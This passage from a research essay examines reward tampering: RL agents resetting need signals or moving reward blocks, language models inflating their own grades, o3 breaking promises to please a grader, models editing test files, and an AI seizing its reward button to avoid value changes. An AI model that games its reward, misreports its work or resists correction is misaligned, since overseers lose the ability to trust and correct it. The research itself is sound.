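$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(D_t-D_{t+1})=D_0-D_T\le 0.75$$

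In some runs, Metoyer gave the agent an action that set all three needs to zero. The action tampers with the reward function's inputs but leaves the function unchanged.

The agents learned with PPO, a standard algorithm that adjusts a policy towards actions that turn out better than expected. Each run lasted two million steps and counted as solved if the agent succeeded at least 90% of the time near the end of training. In DoorKey, agents with the reset action solved the task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In KeyCorridor, agents solved the task in 0 of 20 runs with the action and 20 of 20 without it.

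Agents did better with no needs signal than with one they could reset themselves. With the task reward alone, PPO solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the needs raised this to 20, but also adding the reset action lowered it to 1. This comparison holds only when PPO rescales its learning signal in each batch of experience. Without rescaling, agents with only the task reward never solved DoorKey either. In KeyCorridor, agents with only the task reward solved it in all 20 runs.

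Charging for each press restored the task:

| Price of a reset | DoorKey runs solved | Share of steps spent on resets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

When the reset carried a penalty of 0.1, agents learned more slowly than agents that had no reset, and 7 of the 20 still pressed it at least once per episode. Metoyer predicted before training that only about 3 runs would succeed at that penalty. In a simplified grid, the best policy stops using the reset once the penalty exceeds about 0.011, which lies between the penalty that failed and the lowest one that worked.

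The agents failed even though solving the task would have earned them more reward than tampering alone. An agent that never reaches the goal can earn at most 0.75 in total. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task and found that the best route with resets used the reset once or twice, then solved the task. It earned at least 1.46 on every layout, counting later rewards slightly less. The trained DoorKey agents earned about 0.7. Metoyer made these checks after the experiments and worked out the routes using the full layout, whereas the agents could see only part of it.

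The agents' final policies were close to random, and with slowly growing needs they pressed the reset less often than a random policy would, so it would also be misleading to say they learned to tamper. Metoyer prefers to say that PPO failed to learn the task. Random behavior may already include enough resets to collect most of the 0.75, and these frequent small rewards may drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal, though the experiments don't test this explanation. All but one of the 80 DoorKey agents reached the goal at some point, usually early in training, but hardly any learned from it.

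Some DoorKey agents without a reset found a different exploit. When needs grew quickly, they kept dropping and picking up the key, since each pick-up relieved a need. This is reward hacking without wireheading, because the needs still respond to events in the world. Agents did this in 9 of 20 runs at one growth rate and 18 of 20 at a faster one. In KeyCorridor, no agent was still doing this at the end of training.

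Metoyer tested only one learning algorithm in two small worlds, and the reset was always one action away. The experiments also used a single setting for how strongly PPO encourages random behavior, which may matter a great deal for agents that ended up nearly random.

### Capture without a hypothesis

Neither the apple-collecting agent that learned from the blocks nor Metoyer's agents had an explicit hypothesis about the source of reward. The apple-collecting agent estimates how much reward will follow each action. Metoyer's agents, trained with PPO, have a policy and an estimate of future reward but no model of the world. Their network also has no memory between steps, so the result of a test could affect later actions only through gradual changes to the policy. The apple-collecting agent does have a memory, and its network might contain something that works like a hypothesis, but this wasn't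 examined in the experiments.

The apple collectors are the better evidence that trial and error can lead an agent to take control of a reward channel, because they went straight to the blocks and used them. Metoyer's agents show that an exploitable signal can also ruin learning without directed tampering. Cohen's argument therefore describes one of several routes to tampering. A program that repeats whatever has earned it reward can tamper without meeting his assumptions about forming hypotheses, valuing information and not being biased towards the distal model.

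Distance and effort matter more when an agent discovers tampering by trial and error. Placing blocks on the far side of a room was enough to prevent it, although a planner with a good world model could have worked out what moving them would do. Trial and error is also unlikely to uncover a long plan that yields reward only at the end, such as disabling everyone who might interfere. For that kind of tampering, which worries Cohen most, an agent would still need something like the reasoning he describes.

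### Worlds that contain the agent's program

All of these agents ran on computers outside their worlds. In Botworld, which Soares and Benja Fallenstein created in 2014 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), each agent's program runs inside the world. Botworld is a grid of cells with simple rules, in which each robot carries a small computer whose memory registers other robots can inspect.

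Soares used it to construct a game that AIXI can't win. A robot called Rob has cargo worth \$1, and another, Omega, has cargo worth \$100. Omega will trade only if it reads Rob's first eight registers and finds a simple program there that is certain to drop Rob's cargo on the next turn. Rob has five steps to walk over to Omega, set up those registers, make the trade and return home with the \$100 cargo. A short program written for the purpose does this every time.

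If Rob instead runs AIXItl, a version of AIXI that considers only programs up to a certain length and running time, AIXItl controls only the register that holds Rob's next command. It can't replace itself with the simple program that Omega requires, so it never gets the larger cargo, however long it trains. An AIXI outside Botworld that could choose Rob's program wouldn't have this problem. Connecting AIXItl's output to its own code might help, but Soares points out that the result would no longer be AIXItl, and few of the theorems about AIXI would apply to it.

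This argument is about a precisely specified world, and nobody can run the experiment because AIXItl is far too slow. The scenario also involves no tampering, since Rob's reward is a fixed function of what Rob observes. The argument still bears on the five-link chain from box to code, because an agent like this could cover a camera but couldn't choose to rewrite the code that reads its reward, which isn't among its actions.

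*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* examines when a program inside a world has a boundary. It considers worlds that, like the Game of Life, can run any computation and follow the same local rule everywhere. An agent in such a world is a set of internal cells, input cells and output cells. The paper proves that if the input cells are exactly the outside cells that can affect the internal ones within some number of steps, the program is equivalent to an ordinary agent that observes part of its environment and acts on it. In the Game of Life, for example, a cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its 8 neighbours, and its state after two steps also depends on the 16 cells around those.

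An embedded program can have the usual boundary between agent and world, but only if nothing can reach its interior except through its inputs. If designers counted only a camera's cells as inputs, a stray pattern that reached the memory by another path would violate this condition. If they counted every surrounding cell as an input, the same pattern would be an observation, even if it destroyed the program.

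The paper also considers an agent that writes to the very boundary region it reads from, so that all it observes is its own actions. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent would make such an input constant. This agent has a different aim, called interactivity, which is high when its future behavior is complex but its past makes that behavior easier to predict:

$$K(\text{future})-K(\text{future}\mid\text{past})$$

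As before, $K$ is the length of the shortest program, which here starts either from nothing or from the past behavior. A constant input scores almost nothing. The experiments estimate the difference between the two lengths by comparing the errors of a predictor that has stopped learning with those of one that continues to learn. Linear networks kept their score up by producing slowly changing waves, and deeper ones did better. Networks with standard nonlinear activations collapsed into unpredictable output, perhaps partly because the training method is unstable for them.

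An agent with full control over its own input therefore need not settle on one fixed signal if its goal rewards continued learning. But the agent receives no external reward, so there is no distal quantity for it to neglect. The networks also ran on an ordinary computer, not inside a Game of Life, and their score depended on parameters they couldn't directly observe or overwrite.

In every one of these worlds, the experimenters decided in advance where the agent ended, so no agent had to work out which part of its world was its reward input. Majha and colleagues chose what the blue tile could change, Metoyer chose which action reset the needs, and Soares specified which register held Rob's commands. Kumar and colleagues describe their own world as only partially embedded, because an agent can't touch its source code or the activity of its network. They could measure tampering only by comparing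 the reward written to the blocks with the reward read from them, and they say they have no principled way to distinguish active tampering from a failure to keep the blocks in order.

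## Trained language models, where reward changes the agent

Developers train most large language models in two stages. In pretraining, an algorithm teaches a neural network to predict text by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model answers prompts, a grader scores the answers, and an algorithm uses the scores as reward to adjust the weights again. The grader can be a person, another model or an automatic check, such as a program that tests the model's code. Reward therefore changes the rule by which the model chooses its answers, whereas AIXI receives reward as an input and keeps choosing by the same rule. The model need not receive its reward as an input at all.

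### Reward as an update to the weights

The simplest algorithm of this kind, REINFORCE, changes the weights $\theta$ after each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\eta\,(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the network gives that answer, and the term beginning with $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction in which to move the weights to make the answer more likely. The reward $r$ only scales the move. The baseline $b$ is often a running average of recent rewards, so the answer becomes more likely if its reward is above that average and less likely if it is below. The step size is set by $\eta$. Algorithms that work this way are called policy-gradient methods, and they include PPO, which Metoyer used.

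Suppose a toy model has a single weight. The weight starts at 0, which gives the model an even chance of covering its camera or working honestly. The model covers the camera and earns a reward of 1, against a baseline of 0.6. With a step size of 1, the weight rises by $0.4\times 0.5=0.2$, and the probability of covering the camera next time rises to about 0.55. A reward of 0 would have lowered it to about 0.43.

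AIXI, in the same position, would observe the reward of 1 and reject the distal model. The toy model never observes the reward and has no hypotheses to reject. Its "experiment" only changes it slightly, so that it covers cameras more often. Cohen's argument assumed that the test leaves the agent's decision rule unchanged, but under a policy gradient, any reward that differs from the baseline changes that rule, including a reward for honest work.

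The baseline also means that a model that secured the maximum reward forever would keep whatever habits it had at the time. If every answer earns 1, the running average climbs towards 1, $r-b$ shrinks towards zero, and the weights stop changing. An agent that wanted something other than reward might secure the maximum reward mainly to stop training from changing it.

### Whether trained systems aim at reward

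In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that systems trained this way need not care about reward at all. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward to finishing the task when it can do only one.

In Turner's main example, a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a can. The updates strengthen the computations that led to the reward, which were about recognizing and grabbing trash. Later the robot works out that the button causes the updates. It could seize the button, but pressing it would mostly train the robot to press it again, and nothing so far has trained the robot to want updates. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" to make it easier to see why this plan is odd. A robot that cares about trash has a reason to leave the button alone, because it can foresee that pressing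 it would turn it into a robot that presses buttons instead of picking up trash.

Turner points out that the real world doesn't meet the conditions of the theorems people sometimes cite in reply, which guarantee convergence to the policy with the highest reward. An agent that tried every action at least once, as the theorems require, would soon destroy itself. Training does select for high reward, as people also commonly reply, but it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies high reward. If the robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training equally favors reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but most people don't make that their aim.

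While nobody interferes with the channel, the distal and proximal models predict the same rewards, so Bayes' rule leaves the ratio of their weights unchanged. Selection works similarly, because aiming at the number on the box leads to the same actions and rewards as aiming at the number in the image, so the rewards alone can't favor either aim.

Turner expected capable agents to have some weaker desires for reward, as some people do, and he had not worked out how pretraining on language changes the argument. In September 2023 he added a note that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, which don't plan with a model of the world. This excludes AIXI, which he agrees would take control of its reward, and planners like the simulated agent that walked to a blue tile to alter its own reward. Turner considers AIXI's behavior irrelevant in practice because he knows of no training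 method that produces something like AIXI in the limit.

The hosts of Hear This Idea put Turner's argument to Cohen. Cohen's main reply is that an agent that has to learn its goal while acting, like his player of unfamiliar video games, must treat some observation as evidence about that goal, and can interfere with that observation. This holds whether or not the observation is ever used to update the agent's weights.

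Cohen also considers it very unlikely that an agent that isn't trying to get reward could get far more of it than any person could. He accepts that evolution didn't produce people who aim at leaving descendants, but he calls evolution a slow and fairly dumb optimizer that can test policies only on real lives. Sperm banks, for example, are too recent to have shaped human desires. A training algorithm with a learned model of the world could test policies in imagined situations, including ones with sperm banks, and discard the policies that pursue a stand-in for reward.

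Turner is right that nothing in the update rule makes reward a goal. A model can become very good at a task without representing reward. Cohen's point about trying doesn't refute this, because a system that tries hard to do the task will also earn a lot of reward as long as doing the task is rewarded. Cohen's other point, about imagined situations, relies on a world model, so it concerns systems outside the limits Turner later set on his claim.

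But Cohen is right that a system which must discover its goal needs evidence about that goal, and that such evidence can be faked. Turner's trash-collecting robot avoids this problem only because its goal is already fixed. His argument from selection also weakens when training rewards answers that don't accomplish the task. For example, if a program that checks code has a flaw, answers that exploit the flaw get more reward than answers that simply fail, and training favors whatever produces the exploits.

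Language models fit neither description neatly. They are trained with policy gradients, but they also infer from each prompt what someone wants. Pretraining also exposes them to text about graders and rewards before they receive any reward. Turner thought the most direct way for an agent to become a reward optimizer was to already make some decisions for the sake of reward and have further training strengthen that tendency. Pretraining could supply the initial tendency.

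### Models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting asked when manipulation beats honest work and then trained language models in a setting that meets the condition. In their theory, the designers' intended reward depends on the true state of the world, while the reward the agent gets depends only on an observation. They make three assumptions:

- Some manipulating action always produces the maximum reward of 1.
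- Honest work earns at most $r_{\text{task}}$ per step on average, which is less than 1.
- The manipulating action is available in every state.

Let $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, be the factor by which each further step of delay reduces a reward's value. Manipulating at every step is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$. Working honestly for one step, even if every later step then earns the maximum, is worth at most $r_{\text{task}}+\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The difference is at least

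$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\Big(r_{\text{task}}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big)=1-r_{\text{task}}>0$$

so the best policy always manipulates. If honest work earns 0.6, each honest step costs the agent at least 0.4, the same figure as in the earlier example of the box and the camera. That example also included the agent's doubt about the proximal model and the price of a test. Africa and Ting need neither, because they ask what is best in a known world. Their third assumption also rules out operators who switch the agent off. And the result concerns the best policy, which a learning algorithm may not find, as Metoyer's agents with a reset action showed.

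Africa and Ting trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with REINFORCE for 500 rounds per task. The models had to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, or summarize a news story in one sentence. An automatic measure scored each summary by comparing it with a reference summary. In one condition, the reward was the true score. In another, the models also graded themselves, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the third, their own grade was the reward.

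When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, its average reward rose to about 0.95 while its true score was about 0.05. When the true score was the reward, both were about 0.20. Self-assigned grades exceeded the true scores by about 0.92 for summaries and 0.20 for film reviews. But models whose grades didn't affect their reward also overrated their summaries, by about 0.55, so control over the reward accounts for only about 0.37 of the 0.92 gap. Some of the rest may come from how the true score is measured, since a good summary can share few words with the reference. On film reviews and arithmetic, where the right answer is clear, models whose grades didn't affect their reward showed almost no inflation.

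The theory explains the high grades but not the poor summaries. A model that gives itself a 1 gets the same reward for a good summary as for nonsense, so it loses nothing by writing well. But because the reward no longer depends on quality, the updates do nothing to improve the summaries or even to preserve their quality. Mistral still got 75 per cent of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat honest work and manipulation as two sources of reward. In this condition, though, correct answers earned no extra reward, so Mistral may simply have kept an ability it already had.

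Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, removed the direct incentive to give high ratings. A small model, Qwen3.5-2B, answered questions that were mostly about itself and then rated each answer from 0 to 9, without being given criteria. The rating became the answer's reward, but training rewarded the rating step only for naming a valid number. Zhong ran this 60 times from the same starting weights, with the same prompts in the same order, and the resulting models varied widely. Some wrote that they had human-like feelings, one wrote like a party loyalist, another produced hyphenated nonsense, and another wrote that its own answer deserved full marks.

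Zhong calls this mostly a toy project, but it shows how much such a system can differ from the example of the box and the camera. The same weights produce the answers and the ratings, so an update that changes the answers can also change how the model rates them. These runs had no fixed quantity for the reward to measure, which a distal model would need.

### Teaching a model what its grader wants

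A model that aims at its developers' intentions behaves the same as one that aims at its grader's approval whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell the two apart, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) changes what models believe about the grader. It defines reward-seeking as how much a model's behavior depends on such beliefs.

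The researchers generated thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, set in a fictional world. In one set, an automatic grader at OpenAI prefers one style of code and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite style. The other set reverses these preferences. The researchers trained one copy of a model on each set and gave both copies the same tasks. The documents described only the preferences, never a model acting on them, so the copies had no behavior to imitate.

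Describing only the grader's preference would not have been enough. A model that then adopted the grader's style might be seeking approval, or might assume that users want the same thing. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style. It concluded that the leadership would want to obey the law, and changed its code. Putting two parties in direct conflict removes this ambiguity. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, defines the result as

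$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate}_f(G_f,D_{\neg f})-\text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

The first term is how often the model shows a feature $f$ when it believes the grader $G$ wants $f$ and the other party $D$ wants the opposite. The second term is the same rate when the preferences are reversed. A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference more than $D$'s.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's model o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run that trained capabilities, without safety training. They began with harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap between the grader and every other party grew from the early version to the late one. The gaps between the other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. The increase was clear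 on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two.

They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. In one condition, it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while the leadership demanded honesty. In the other, it believed the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
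|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87 per cent is close to how often the late version broke its promise before it read any documents. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behavior, although it also learned that the leadership wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar result.

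To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please the leadership. The method identified the right party for each copy on short programming tasks, but on three other sets of tasks it wrongly indicated that the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers then tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat by editing the files that tested their code. On one style choice, the average gap in the grader's favor was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15.

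In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model could mean either that it doesn't seek reward or that the documents failed to change its beliefs. Their own evidence that the effect grows during training comes from a single run.

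### Why training might favor reward-seeking

Turner suggested that reward-seeking might grow because thoughts about reward could help with many tasks. If an agent trains on mazes and sonnets, its maze-solving habits earn reward only in mazes, while thoughts about reward could help with both. *Physics of RL* (2026) presents a toy mathematical model of this idea, in which each attempt at a task uses either reasoning about reward or a skill specific to that task, and practice improves whichever was used. If reasoning about reward starts with an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as the specific skills do, adding enough different tasks eventually makes it dominate. *Physics of RL* cautions that several of the model's assumptions are unrealistic.

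Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduced a more general framework in December 2026. The framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Van der Weij and colleagues tested it on several models and training set-ups. They want such measurements to provide a common way to test the so far mostly qualitative arguments about how traits spread.

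*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) takes a related approach, using the Price equation, which evolutionary biologists use to explain how the average level of a trait changes. The equation's selection term depends on how strongly the trait correlates with success. In a model trained on school mathematics problems, the initial correlation between an internal feature and reward indicated whether the feature would become stronger or weaker. By the same reasoning, selection can't separate aiming at what the developers intended from aiming at the grader's approval on tasks where both aims lead to the same answers. Something else has to separate them, such as a flawed grader or a difference in how easily each aim carries over to new tasks.

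### Which models of reward these tests separate

An observer can describe the behavior in the self-grading experiment with the proximal model, but the experiment does not show that the language models held that model themselves. The language models never saw their rewards, and they could give high grades without any belief about where reward came from. The same description would fit the toy model with one weight.

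The o3 experiment shows more, because changing a belief changed what the model did. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found an internal representation of the grader in another model, Claude Fable 5, and that suppressing it during training changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward. So for some language models, the grader helps explain their behavior and is not just an observer's way of describing it.

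But o3 was choosing between goals, not between a distal and a proximal model in Cohen's sense. Cohen's agent already has the goal of getting reward and is unsure whether reward follows the box or the camera. The documents stated what the grader rewarded and what the leadership wanted instead, and the experiment measured which of the two o3 served. Because the experiment supplied o3's beliefs, o3 had no reason to run a test of its own, so the results can't show whether a language model would give up reward to find out where reward comes from.

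The design is closer to Kenton and colleagues' proposal to disconnect the image from the box and see which one an agent keeps pursuing. Their method required retraining the agent after each change. Training a language model on documents can change its beliefs without any new rewards, but it does so by changing the model's weights. Højmark and colleagues therefore have to assume that this training changed nothing else that matters, and they did not check this broadly.

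Their experiment also makes only one distinction within the reward channel, between what the developers want and what the grader approves. The grader's verdict is followed by a recorded score and an update to the weights, and a model that cared about any of the three would have acted the same way in these tests. *Physics of RL* makes no claim about whether a reward-seeking model thinks about what the grader wants, what will update its weights or what number is in a particular memory cell. The regress of ever more proximal models therefore remains unresolved for language models too.

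A commenter on that post distinguishes whether a system plans ahead from whether it treats the grading process as something it can change. A health coach that earns reward for its user's heart rate and step count might take over the computer that records them, or it might force the user to exercise all day. Both could involve planning, but only the first tampers with the reward channel. In the tests of honesty and coding style, o3 tried to satisfy the grader without tampering with the grading. The models that Redwood trained to edit their test files did change the grading process, though they could have learned this by trial and error, like the simulated agents that moved the blocks.

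Højmark and colleagues also count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants approval for its own sake or for some further purpose, such as avoiding modification. A model with the second motive would care about the last link in the chain because of how an update would change it. Turner's essay includes a similar remark from the researcher Quintin Pope, that an AI might take control of the reward button just to prevent unwelcome changes to its values. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) gives a reason to expect the second motive to be less common. It requires the extra thought that approval is only a means to something else, and that thought may fade if the model never uses it in training.

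Researchers could extend the same method to these later links. One set of documents could describe a fault that records high scores for answers the grader rejects, and another could describe high scores that never lead to an update. A model that followed the recorded score when the grader disagreed would be pursuing a more proximal link. A model that cared only about whether its weights changed would fit neither the distal nor the proximal model, because its aim would be about its own weights rather than the source of its reward.
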